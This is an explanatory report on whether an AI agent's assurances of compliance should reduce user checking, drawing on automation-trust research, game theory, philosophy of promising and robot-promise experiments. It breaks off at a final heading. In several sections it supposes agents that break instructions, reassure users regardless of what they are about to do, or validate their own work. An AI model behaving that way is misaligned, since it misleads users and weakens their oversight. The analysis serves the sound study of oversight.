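# How an AI agent's assurances of compliance affect user oversight and trust

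## What an assurance of compliance is and what it means to oversee an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Users tell agents what to do and what to leave alone, and an agent will often reply with an assurance of compliance, which is a statement that it will stay within those limits. An agent can easily produce such a statement, and the user still has to decide whether to watch the work. Research on trust in automation, which developed around autopilots and industrial control, bears on that decision, as does much newer research on AI assistants.

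Suppose a user asks an agent to review a folder of forty supplier contracts, list the ones that renew automatically, and edit none of them. The agent answers, "I won't change anything." The user cannot tell from this answer which actions it rules out, or how reliably the agent will keep to it an hour later. The agent might open a contract in a word processor that updates a date field on saving, correct a misspelt company name if it considers a typo too small to count, or save its list in the same folder, which changes the folder but none of the contracts.

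### Five things the agent could offer

"I won't change anything" has the form of a promise, a commitment to act in a certain way. To find out whether the agent kept it, the user needs to compare the contracts before and after the task, for instance by checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents, which will almost certainly change if even a comma does). It is harder to establish whether the agent keeps its promises in general, because that takes a record of many tasks in which it made the promise and then met some reason to break it, such as a typo worth fixing. Tasks without such a reason provide little evidence.

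The agent could instead offer a forecast of adherence: "There is about a 2 per cent chance that I will alter a contract." This does not commit the agent to anything, and no single review can refute it, because the forecast allows for an occasional altered contract. Testing it requires many comparable reviews with the same forecast, of which about two in a hundred should contain a violation, meaning an action that breaks the explicit instruction. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the probability of *n* clean reviews in a row would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 149. A tester who has watched a hundred clean reviews therefore cannot exclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a violation rate above 2 per cent.

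A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, such as opening each contract in a viewer, extracting the renewal clause, and writing the results to a new file elsewhere. The user can compare it with a log of the agent's actions and, unlike with a bare promise, can object to a step before the agent takes it. But an agent may follow every step of the plan and still violate the instruction, for example by altering a file through a side effect that neither it nor the user foresaw.

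After finishing the work, the agent may give a completion report, such as "I read all forty contracts and changed none." By then the facts are fixed, and the same checksums will confirm or refute the report. Users can easily mistake this report, written by the model that did the work, for a record like the version history, which the file system produces independently of the agent's account.

An enforced limit restricts what the agent can do, whatever it has promised. If the software gives the agent read-only access to the folder, its attempts to edit will fail. To verify the limit, the user or an administrator can inspect the permissions, test whether an edit fails, and look for other routes, such as a synchronised copy of the folder where the agent has full rights. The limit covers only the actions it specifies, so read-only access does not stop the agent from emailing the contracts to the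 wrong address. If the agent says its access is read-only, that is another statement for the user to check.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of chatbot conversations, separates "verification signifiers", words that suggest evidence exists, from material that a user can inspect. It examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the chatbots' answers, 31.9 per cent invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33 per cent contained a written-out web address. The percentages don't describe agents' promises, because the study covered claims made in conversation, not reviews of file edits. The distinction still helps to sort what agents offer users. "I won't change anything" and "I changed nothing" are both signifiers, while a list of matching checksums is material the user can inspect.

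How much of this evidence a user should demand depends on what happens to the work next. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider code that repairs a failing test. If a developer reads the code before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding program. If the agent commits the same code without review, the main concern becomes how severe a failure would be, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the program breaks in use. Their framework is conceptual and has no data behind it, but the point seems right for the contracts too. An agent that breaks its promise can do much more damage when it is working on the only signed originals of the forty files than when it is working on duplicates.

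### Trust, reliance and monitoring

Researchers distinguish checking someone's work from distrusting them, although ordinary speech equates the two. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which much later work builds, treats trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour based on the agent's work or word. Monitoring is also behaviour, specifically observable checking, such as reading the agent's changes, watching its actions or running tests.

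Lee and See collect older definitions of trust, including one from the psychologist Julian Rotter that is very close to the subject of this report. In 1967, he defined trust as the expectancy that one can rely on another's word or promise. The most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. *Trust Us* reconciles trust as an attitude with trust as a willingness in a simple model of trust in AI. In this model, a person weighs their attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is their willingness. A user could therefore hand over the duplicates to an agent but not the originals, without changing their opinion of the agent, because handing over the originals seems riskier.

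According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only so far as circumstances permit. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability can all intervene. The user with the forty contracts may suspect that the agent will edit a clause or two and still not check, because she has no time to compare the files before a meeting. She then relies heavily on the agent and doesn't monitor it, even though she has little trust in it. Her colleague may think the agent entirely dependable and compare every file anyway, because the firm requires it. Lee and See also point out that trust can be specific to a function. A user might accept the agent's list of renewal clauses without checking it but watch the folder closely for edits.

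There is some evidence that real users behave in these ways, though none of it concerns promises. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who described AI tools as error-prone but used them heavily because the tools were available at any hour and did not judge them. The students trusted teaching staff but avoided asking them. These interviews can show that the pattern exists, but eight people are too few to show how common it is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it.

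The larger study, *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), concludes that checking chatbot information has become a routine that does not depend on trust, but its evidence is less solid than it first appears. Pyae surveyed 153 people, mostly young, mostly students and nearly all regular chatbot users. About two thirds agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and the correlation between this answer and general trust was 0.01 (95 per cent interval −0.15 to 0.17). Each attitude was measured with only one question, and people may not check as often as they report. When Pyae removed five respondents who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12 (interval −0.28 to 0.04). That result is consistent with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less, and at least one earlier study of automation found that people who trusted a system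 more monitored it less effectively.

A study of assurances therefore has to measure monitoring itself. A questionnaire on trust is not a substitute, and neither is a count of how often people accept what the system gives them, since, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, a person may accept a machine's suggestion because it matches what they already thought. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that conversation records are also incomplete, because they capture a user who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" but miss one who looks the matter up in another window.

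Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. An agent's forecast is likewise well calibrated if violations turn up about as often as it stated. Calibration alone is not enough in either case. An agent that attached "2 per cent" to every task might be right on average but would not help the user pick out the risky ones. Lee and See call the missing quality "resolution", meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

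### When too little checking counts as complacency

The worry about assurances is that they will make people complacent, a term with a fairly strict meaning in automation research. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) give three conditions on which most definitions agree: a human operator is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some normative rate, and misses failures as a result. They take these conditions from Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

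The second condition matters most and is the easiest to forget. Suppose the agent altered one of the forty contracts and the user opened ten at random. She had a 75 per cent chance of missing the alteration, so whether she found it does not show whether she checked enough. Checking nothing does not prove complacency either, because with a verified read-only limit in place there may be no edits to find. Merritt and colleagues report the same complaint from within the field, that some researchers infer complacency only after an error has occurred. This is somewhat circular, because the only evidence of complacency is then the error it is supposed to explain. The alternative is to compare how much people check with an optimal rate, which depends on the chance of a violation, the harm it would do and the effort of checking. How to combine these is a question for theory.

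Defining a standard for good monitoring can change how existing data are interpreted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. Applying the model to earlier results showed that people with constantly reliable automation did incur a higher penalty than they should have. Yet their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that reliable automation lulls operators into neglect.

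People can also stop monitoring a system they do not much trust, simply because they have other work to do. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as mainly a matter of where attention goes. In one experiment they review, operators doing several tasks at once were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but reliability made no difference to operators with a single task. Two other research teams moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, and complacency persisted. This applies directly to agents, since a user usually hands over the contract review to do something else.

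### Algorithmic assurances

*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) is the fullest attempt to explain how a machine can earn the right amount of trust, though it predates today's agents. The title comes from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, who gave perhaps the best-known verbal assurance that deserved no weight. The paper surveys "algorithmic assurances", which are components that engineers program into an agent to calibrate its users' trust. It concentrates on "soft" assurances, which are meant to affect users, and leaves out "hard" ones, such as formal proofs for a certifying authority.

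In their survey, Israelsen and Ahmed arrange these assurances from integral to supplemental, according to how much the agent's core function depends on them. The most integral is value alignment, in which the agent pursues what the user wants and its good behaviour is itself the assurance. Next are models simple enough for users to read, human-like behaviour, and arrangements in which the user supplies information or decisions during the task. The agent's assessments of its own limits and visual displays of its results are closer to the supplemental end. The most supplemental assurances are raw data and the agent's performance, from which users draw their own conclusions. Removing a supplemental assurance doesn't change how the agent works. Israelsen and Ahmed regard supplemental assurances as typically weaker, able to encourage appropriate behaviour in the user but dependent on how people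 respond. They warn designers not to expect these assurances to achieve what integral ones can.

An agent's forecast that it will comply would count as self-assessment. The survey's recurring example is an unmanned vehicle that must escape a pursuer through a road network while a human supervises. In an earlier version of the survey, Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, lists a stated probability of success among the assurances such a vehicle might give. The later survey includes a proposal to express the machine's confidence as a single number from −1 to 1, based on five components, including the quality of its planning method and its past performance. At the time, researchers had worked out only two of the five quantitatively.

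A bare "I won't change anything" meets Israelsen and Ahmed's loosest definition of an assurance, which covers any property or behaviour that raises or lowers trust. It does not meet their stricter one, because an agent that edits files in one review out of five can say it as easily as an agent that never does, so the statement cannot calibrate anyone's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed also consider only beliefs about a machine's competence, its predictability and the normality of the situation, whereas a promise concerns the speaker's integrity, meaning whether it keeps its word. The promise may be closer to what they call an implicit assurance, a feature that users read as a sign of how trustworthy a machine is, although no designer meant it as one. Their example is a robot with old tyres, which people may trust less whatever its planning software can do.

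Israelsen and Ahmed also argue that designers should focus on users' behaviour and treat reported trust with caution. They cite a study in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported without a matching change in their behaviour. An assurance might likewise make the user with the forty contracts feel easier without changing how she checks them, or reduce her checking without changing her stated opinion of the agent. They listed as an open question at the time whether anyone could trace a causal path from a specific assurance to a specific behaviour.

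## When an assurance should reduce checking, in theory

Whether people should check an agent less after it promises to behave can partly be calculated, and the answer depends largely on how often the agent makes the same promise in cases where it goes on to misbehave. Whether people actually do check less has to be tested by experiment.

### The checking rule

The user with the forty contracts must decide whether to compare the files when the agent has finished. Let *p* be the probability that the agent violates her instruction, *d* the probability that a check catches the violation in time, *L* the loss she avoids by catching it, and *c* the cost of the check. On average the check saves her *p* × *d* × *L*, so she should make it when

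*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Dividing by *d* × *L* gives a threshold: she should check when *p* exceeds *c* / (*d* × *L*).

In an invented example, the agent alters a contract in 8 per cent of such reviews, and a comparison of the files catches 90 per cent of these violations before they do harm. An uncaught violation costs the firm £500, and the comparison costs £10 of the user's time. The check saves an average of 0.08 × 0.9 × 500, or £36, so it is well worth £10. It breaks even when the chance of a violation is 10 / 450, or about 2.2 per cent, and the user can stop checking once she has good reason to put the chance below that.

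Weather forecasters use a closely related rule, the cost-loss model. Under this model, a highways department should grit the roads when the probability of frost exceeds the cost of gritting divided by the loss it prevents. Like the checking rule, the model is prescriptive. Roulston and Smith point out in *The boy who cried wolf* that the standard model specifies how a user should respond to a forecast, and that describing how people do respond requires a different model.

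Under this rule, an assurance often won't change whether she should check. If the files are the only signed originals and an alteration would cost £5,000, the threshold drops to 0.22 per cent, and few assurances could justify an estimate that low. If they are duplicates worth £50, the threshold is 22 per cent, and she needn't check even if the agent has promised nothing. A script that compares checksums for £1 also lowers the threshold to 0.22 per cent, so an assurance can save her little when checks are cheap. Timing also matters. If the danger is that the agent emails a contract to a competitor, a check made the next morning has a *d* close to zero. Under the rule that check isn't worth making, but the risk remains, so she needs an enforced limit or a check before the message goes out.

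### What an assurance adds

An assurance can change the decision only through *p*, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *v* be the share of violating runs in which the agent gives the assurance beforehand, and *h* the share of compliant runs in which it does so. After an assurance, the probability of a violation is

*p* × *v* / (*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *h*)

Say that 80 of 1,000 reviews contain a violation, and that the agent says "I won't change anything" in 90 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the other 920. The user hears the assurance 72 times before a violation and 874 times before a clean review. The chance of a violation after the assurance is 72 / 946, or about 7.6 per cent, and checking is still well worth doing.

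Now suppose that the agent gives the assurance in only 20 per cent of the violating reviews, perhaps because it usually mentions a planned edit. The user hears the assurance before 16 violations and, as before, 874 clean reviews. The chance of a violation falls to 16 / 890, or about 1.8 per cent. A check would now save £8 on average and cost £10, so she should skip it. At these stakes, the break-even point is about 25 per cent. If the agent gives the assurance in a larger share of its violating reviews, she should keep checking.

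Much of the value of the more informative assurance comes from the tasks in which the agent omits it. In those tasks, the chance of a violation rises to 64 in 110, or 58 per cent. If an agent gives the assurance every time, *v* and *h* both equal 1, the formula returns the original 8 per cent, and the user learns nothing. The same happens whenever *v* and *h* are equal. A developer who trains an agent to reassure users in every task, perhaps because users like it, removes any information the assurance might have carried.

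Trusting the wrong assurance also costs much more than ignoring a good one. A user who always checks loses £14 per review on average, counting both checks and uncaught violations. If she skips the check whenever the more informative agent gives its assurance, she loses about £12.30, which is £1.70 less. If she does the same with the agent that reassures her before 90 per cent of its violations, she loses about £37. A user who doesn't know which of these agents she has should therefore keep checking until she has evidence, which a pleasant tone does not provide.

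### Cheap talk

Why would an agent that is about to break an instruction withhold the assurance? Economists have studied the human version of this question as cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) define in *Cheap Talk* as costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. They reject both the view that such talk is worthless and the view that it reliably leads people to good outcomes.

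In their simplest example, a worker named Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer does not. If Sally enjoys the demanding job only when her ability is high, and the easy job only when it is low, she has no reason to lie. She states her ability, the employer believes her, and both do well. If instead the demanding job pays better and she would take it whatever her ability, she claims high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing. Making the claim is equally easy in both cases, but only in the first does her interest in being believed depend on whether the claim is true.

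Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out what happens between these extremes. Suppose an agent's reliability at a task may be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and model the agent as preferring that the user think it 0.1 more reliable than it is. The agent cannot credibly state its exact reliability, because if the user subtracts 0.1 from every claim, the agent adds another 0.1. But it can credibly say "risky" if its reliability is below 0.3 and "safe" otherwise. The user takes these words to mean 0.15 and 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. An agent at 0.2 would like the user to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best to admit that it is risky. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even these two words convey no information. In this model, then, an agent with a mild slant towards reassurance can convey roughly how reliable it is, but not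 a precise percentage.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If Susan wants to have dinner with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. He will go there if he believes her, which gives her a reason to go there too.

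The assurance "I won't change anything" does badly on the second test. A user who believes the assurance will check less, so a violation is less likely to be discovered. If the agent's conduct depends at all on the risk of detection, being believed weakens its reason to comply. Whether the assurance is self-signalling depends on how developers trained the agent. If they trained it to be useful to the user, it might do best to announce an edit it expects to make, because a user misled about the edit is worse off. But an agent trained on users' approval might do best to reassure them regardless of what it is about to do.

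Whatever an agent's incentives, its assurance is informative only about violations it can foresee. Sally knows her ability, but an agent may not know that the word processor will update a date field on saving. If it doesn't, it will give the assurance as often before this violation as before a clean run, however honest it is.

Farrell and Rabin explain that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says and the speaker, knowing this, might as well talk at random. They think it absurd to expect this of people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems a sensible way to treat an agent's assurance too, although the answer depends on the agent's training, which the user can't inspect.

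### Why human promises can still inform

People keep more promises than these models predict. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than they should according to game theory. They cite a bargaining experiment in which participants who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum, and conclude that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

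A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how a promise could become believable. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners, Susan and Roberto, choose between high and low effort. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If one slacks while the other works, the slacker gets 8 and the worker 5. Susan gains 1 by slacking whatever Roberto does, so her promise to work hard gives him no reason to believe she will. But if guilt over breaking her word would lower her payoff by more than 1, working hard is always her best choice, and Roberto can believe her.

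People keep promises partly because they would feel guilty about breaking them, and this guilt presumably grows with how much the other person was relying on the promise. Some people also dislike lying even when nobody relies on what they said. Reputation and sanctions are external deterrents that work only if somebody notices the broken promise. Known promise-breakers lose customers or friends and may have to pay damages.

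It is doubtful how much of this applies to an AI agent. Whether an AI system can feel guilt is an open question, and the user has no grounds for relying on it. Training could produce something that works like a dislike of lying. If developers penalise false statements, an agent may give the assurance less often when it plans to make an edit, which lowers *v*. Reputation matters mainly to the developer, because the agent that reviews the contracts may not remember the user afterwards. The developer can lose customers over broken assurances and can retrain the model, but only if users discover the violations, which requires somebody to keep checking. These pressures affect a model's average behaviour over months, so they give the user little reason to believe a particular assurance.

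The wording of a promise may therefore suggest more than is there. In an analysis that van Roojen quotes at the start of *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, T. M. Scanlon treats "I promise to be there at ten" as equivalent to "I will be there at ten. Trust me." The speaker claims an intention and indicates that he takes seriously having declared it. An agent can produce both the "I will" and the "Trust me", but the user has to find out separately whether anything in the agent corresponds to the second. Experimenters have directly tested whether people respond to a machine's promise as they would to a person's.

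An assurance might also be useful because making it could change what the agent does next. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić, 2012) mentions a story that Charles de Gaulle, on deciding to give up smoking, announced it on national television, and notes that such a declaration might be a special incentive to quit. A language model has no public to face, but it produces each action based on the preceding text, including its own "I won't change anything", so that sentence could act as a second copy of the instruction.

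If so, even an assurance that the agent gives every time could be useful, because it would lower *p* in all runs, though it would not help the user tell one run from another. With the figures above, it would have to prevent about 72 per cent of violations before she could stop checking. Researchers can measure what an assurance reveals by comparing violations in runs where the agent happened to give one with violations in runs where it did not, but to measure what it causes, they must decide at random which runs include one.

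### Promising and predicting

If the agent's developer knows of the 8 per cent violation rate, can the agent still sincerely say "I won't change anything"? Philosophers have debated the same question about people since Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defended promises that the speaker has reason to think she may break.

Marušić's puzzle arises from two principles that seem hard to deny. A promise is sincere only if the speaker believes that she will keep it, and nobody should believe something when the evidence makes its falsehood likely. Yet people promise to stay married for life although they know the divorce rate, so they seem irrational if they believe what they promise and insincere if they don't. Even a 34 per cent chance of falsehood counts as "likely" here. He says that someone who knows a train has a 66 per cent chance of being on time goes against the evidence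 in flatly believing that it will be.

His solution is to distinguish deciding from predicting. Speaking to Marshall in *evidence agency and bad faith*, he gives the example of a marathon that allots places by lottery. A runner has an 80 per cent chance of a place and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of actually running. She can't control the lottery, so she can only predict it and make her plans conditional on the result. Running is up to her, and it makes no sense for her to decide to run on condition that she runs. She should take the second figure as a measure of difficulty and therefore a reason to train hard, but decide whether to run by asking whether it is worth doing. Treating her own conduct as just something else to predict would be a kind of bad faith, Sartre's term for denying one's own freedom.

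D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) object in *Promising to Try* that this overlooks the person receiving the promise. They argue that a promise invites someone to rely on you, and that nobody is entitled to issue that invitation when there is a significant chance of failure. A friend with an unreliable car should promise only to try to meet you at the station, because this warns you to make other arrangements. They allow exceptions, such as when a child will jump from a burning building only if you promise outright to catch her. They also grant that an outright promise may motivate the promiser more, because someone who promised only to try can say "I tried my utmost", which is hard to disprove.

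Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, replies that a promise to try is always wrong when the act is entirely up to the speaker, because it presents a failure that could be the speaker's choice as bad luck. It can also put an unfair burden on the person who receives it. *The Promising Puzzle* agrees with the critics that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but argues that the evidence supports more promises than it first appears to, because other people's failures, or one's own past failures, do not always show that one is likely to fail this time.

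For an agent, the answer may depend on the kind of violation. Correcting a misspelt company name is the kind Marušić has in mind, because nothing forces the agent to do it. A date field that updates itself is more like the unreliable car. But the user's decision about checking is the same in both cases, and here D'Cruz and Kalef seem to me to have the stronger argument. Marušić holds that someone who receives a promise normally treats it as an occasion to trust the speaker, not as evidence to weigh. That describes a marriage much better than it describes a firm's use of software, and even Marušić adds that we must take the other party's trustworthiness into account. The checking rule also gives "a significant chance of failure" a definite meaning, which is a chance high enough to make a precaution worth taking. In the contract example, that is anything above 2.2 per cent.

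Stating an intention therefore differs from predicting one's own behaviour, and the agent need not be the best source for the prediction. In Marušić's smoking example, a doctor who knows the relapse statistics can predict whether the patient will relapse as well as the patient can. Likewise, a developer with the records of ten thousand reviews can predict the agent's behaviour as well as the agent can. An agent can truthfully say both that it intends to leave every contract unaltered and that it alters one in about 8 per cent of such reviews. But a speaker who says both sounds half-hearted, which Marušić takes as a sign that the intention isn't serious, and a developer who prefers confident-sounding agents has a motive to drop the prediction.

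### When checking less is not complacency

The rule implies that a person who monitors a reliable system very little may be doing the right thing. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacent" on similar grounds. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they write that the word blames operators for missing signals when the system's design may be at fault. A miss may also be nobody's fault. If *p* is 1 per cent in the contract example, the user should not check, although she will regret not checking about once in a hundred reviews.

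Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe engineering models of attention in which the chance that a person looks at something depends on its expected value and the effort of looking. Some theorists infer that it is adaptive to check automation less when it has been reliable. However, the best rate of checking depends on the model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found that the optimal strategy for its flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, so by that standard an operator who checked less as the system proved reliable would be careless.

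Against Moray and Inagaki, a policy can be rational only relative to an estimate of *p*, and that estimate may be bad. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a conference paper that Aerossurance also discusses, suggests that instead of talking about complacency we ask whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they chose to tolerate it. In the case of assurances, a user who knows that the agent breaks its word in 8 per cent of reviews and decides not to care has made a choice about *L* and *c*, while one who thinks the figure is near zero because the agent said so is mistaken about *p*.

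Past success can produce the same mistake. In a near miss at Bessacarr in Yorkshire in 2015, a team of railway workers walked back along a line that was still open to trains. They had done so earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be safe again. One uneventful walk is very weak evidence of safety. So is one clean review of an agent, since an agent with an 8 per cent violation rate will pass a single review 92 per cent of the time.

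The rule also omits what a check teaches the user about *p*, because it counts only the damage prevented in the present review. A user who stops checking sees no more violations, whether or not there are any, and may take this as confirmation that there are none. Some checks are therefore worth making even below the threshold, to keep the estimate of *p* accurate. If the user compares the files in one out of ten reviews, chosen at random, she spends £1 per review on average and continues to learn about *p*.

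Explaining the system's reasoning to the person who oversees it is also not enough. Gegoff and colleagues had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 simulated missions with the help of an automated adviser that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. A fuller display of how the adviser reached its scores stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable version, but it did not reduce their acceptance of bad advice from the more reliable one. People with the better adviser still made more accurate decisions overall, so relying on it was reasonable even though it led them to miss some of its errors.

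### Agents that report on their own conduct

The discussion so far has assumed that the check is independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that this independence is easy to lose. People use agents so that they don't have to watch each step, and verification then moves into permissions, logs, tests and reviews. The less a person watches, the more accountability depends on these mechanisms, which Shi and DiFranzo call the reduced-supervision paradox. One danger is that the agent may also write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its own action.

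Suppose the more informative agent from the earlier example gives its assurance beforehand and reports "I changed nothing" afterwards, and suppose the report, taken alone, is exactly as informative as the assurance. If the two statements are independent, Bayes' rule gives a chance of violation that falls from 8 per cent to 1.8 per cent after the first and about 0.4 per cent after the second. If the agent simply repeats in its report whatever it said at the start, the report adds no information and the chance stays at 1.8 per cent. With £2,000 at stake, the threshold for checking is about 0.6 per cent, so a user who treats the repeated statement as independent evidence will skip a check she ought to make.

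Using a second model as a reviewer solves this only in part. Shi and DiFranzo note that a validator can share the agent's blind spots if it works from the same model, context and evidence, and a human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is not much better placed. They looked for public signs of independent validation in 63 papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed the tools an agent acts through, 37 some trace of its actions, 6 a checkpoint before a consequential action, and only 4 a validator separate from the agent. A single researcher did most of the coding, and the sample was hand-picked. Companies may also have controls they don't describe in public, so the counts show only what an outsider can find out, which is roughly the information an ordinary user has.

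Shi and DiFranzo would focus people's attention just before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, where *L* is large and a check still comes in time. They do not conclude that people should approve every step, since constant requests for approval turn into a habit of clicking "yes". They also want developers to document who or what validates the work, which evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails. In the contract review, the checksum comparison is independent in this sense only if a script outside the agent's control runs it.

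## Experiments in which a machine makes, keeps or breaks a promise

Economists test whether people believe unenforceable promises by having strangers play games with each other for small sums of money, and several research teams have replaced one of the players with a machine. Other researchers have had a robot break a promise or make repeated mistakes, and recorded how people treated it afterwards.

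### Promises between people

The standard version of the game comes from *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). Two strangers play once. The first player can choose Out, which gives each of them $5, or In, which lets the second player either take $14 and leave the first with nothing or roll a die. Rolling always gives the second player $10. The first player gets $12, or nothing if the die shows a 1. Before the first player decides, the second can send a message, which may contain a promise to roll.

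Because the payoff also depends on a die, a first player who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether the second player declined to roll or rolled and was unlucky. Similarly, a user who finds a changed date in a contract may not know whether the agent or the word processor changed it. Rolling is worth $10 to the first player on average, so a first player who cares only about expected winnings should choose In if the chance of a roll is above 50 per cent. A second player who cares only about money never rolls, whatever he has promised, so in theory his promise should persuade nobody.

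Promises persuade people, and those who make them mostly keep them. The largest test is a preregistered online experiment with 1,082 participants by Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*. Without messages, 42 per cent of first players chose In (trusted the second player) and 46 per cent of second players rolled (cooperated). When second players could write freely, these figures rose to 56 and 66 per cent. In this group, 62 per cent of first players chose In after a promise, and 79 per cent of the second players who had promised to roll did so. Without a promise, both figures were 49 per cent. *Trust and Promises over Time* lists several other studies in which such promises considerably increased trust and cooperation.

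Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt, arguing that people try to live up to what they think others expect of them. According to Vanberg's (2008) summary of their evidence in *Why do people keep their promises*, second players who thought the first player expected a roll were more likely to roll, with or without messages. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove any wish to impress an onlooker, produced results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

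Guilt may not be the whole explanation. In a version of the game run by Ismayilov, some messages never reached the first player. Among second players whose messages were not delivered, 39 per cent of those who had made a promise rolled, compared with 11 per cent of those who had not. An undelivered promise cannot have raised the first player's expectations, so those who kept one may have felt bound by their own words. Alternatively, trustworthy people may be more likely to make promises. Either way, a promise is useful evidence to the first player that the second will roll.

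### The same promise from a robot

In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) had 162 students at the University of Pisa play this game with the same payoffs in euros. The student was always the first player. The second player was a humanoid robot with a lifelike woman's face, a computer in the form of a light-emitting audio box, or a professional actress. The robot and the box played recordings of the actress's voice. The actress wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still to resemble it as closely as possible. The students knew that the machines made their own decisions by following rules of behaviour.

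Each participant heard one of eight sentences taken from the 2006 experiment. Four contained a promise, such as "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word." The other four, which the experimenters called empty, ranged from "Good luck!" to a request to choose In so that both players would earn more. Participants then rated how human their partner seemed, and the experimenters split the participants at the median rating. The table gives the share who chose In, with the number of people in brackets.

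| Partner | Empty message, everyone | Promise, everyone | Empty message, partner rated humanlike | Promise, partner rated humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actress | 0.54 (26) | 0.68 (22) | 0.53 (15) | 0.86 (14) |
| Robot | 0.76 (25) | 0.84 (25) | 0.85 (13) | 1.00 (10) |
| Computer box | 0.74 (31) | 0.79 (33) | 0.80 (10) | 0.79 (14) |

Across all participants, a promise had no significant effect for any of the three partners, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a useless promise from one that works about as well as promises between people. With the three partners pooled, 68 per cent of participants chose In after an empty message and 78 per cent after a promise, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 23 percentage points. Some of the empty messages also urged participants to choose In, which would have narrowed the gap.

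The paper's main claim is that a promise increases trust in a robot among people who see the robot as humanlike, but the evidence is weak. In that group, 11 of 13 people chose In after an empty message and all 10 did after a promise, so the result depends on two people who chose Out. If two Out choices fell at random among these 23 people, both would be in the empty-message group 31 per cent of the time. Cominelli and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.097 from a test of proportions, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even before doubling it for a two-sided test. They also report a p-value of 0.000 from a permutation test, which is hard to reconcile with the counts.

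The result for the actress is stronger, with a reported one-sided p-value of 0.030, but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07. Participants also rated their partner after deciding whether to trust it, so the decision may have influenced the rating. The experiment was exploratory and had no preregistered plan, and splitting the sample in this way made a chance pattern more likely.

The proposed explanation is still plausible. As with Susan and Roberto, a promise is believable if breaking it would cause the promiser enough discomfort, which in this game means more than €4 worth. People may attribute such discomfort to a partner who seems human but not to a box. The box had a human voice, so if the explanation is right, a voice alone does not make a promise credible. An agent in a text window looks more like the box than the robot, but it can discuss its promise with the user, whereas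 the box spoke only a few scripted sentences.

### An AI partner that talks before it plays

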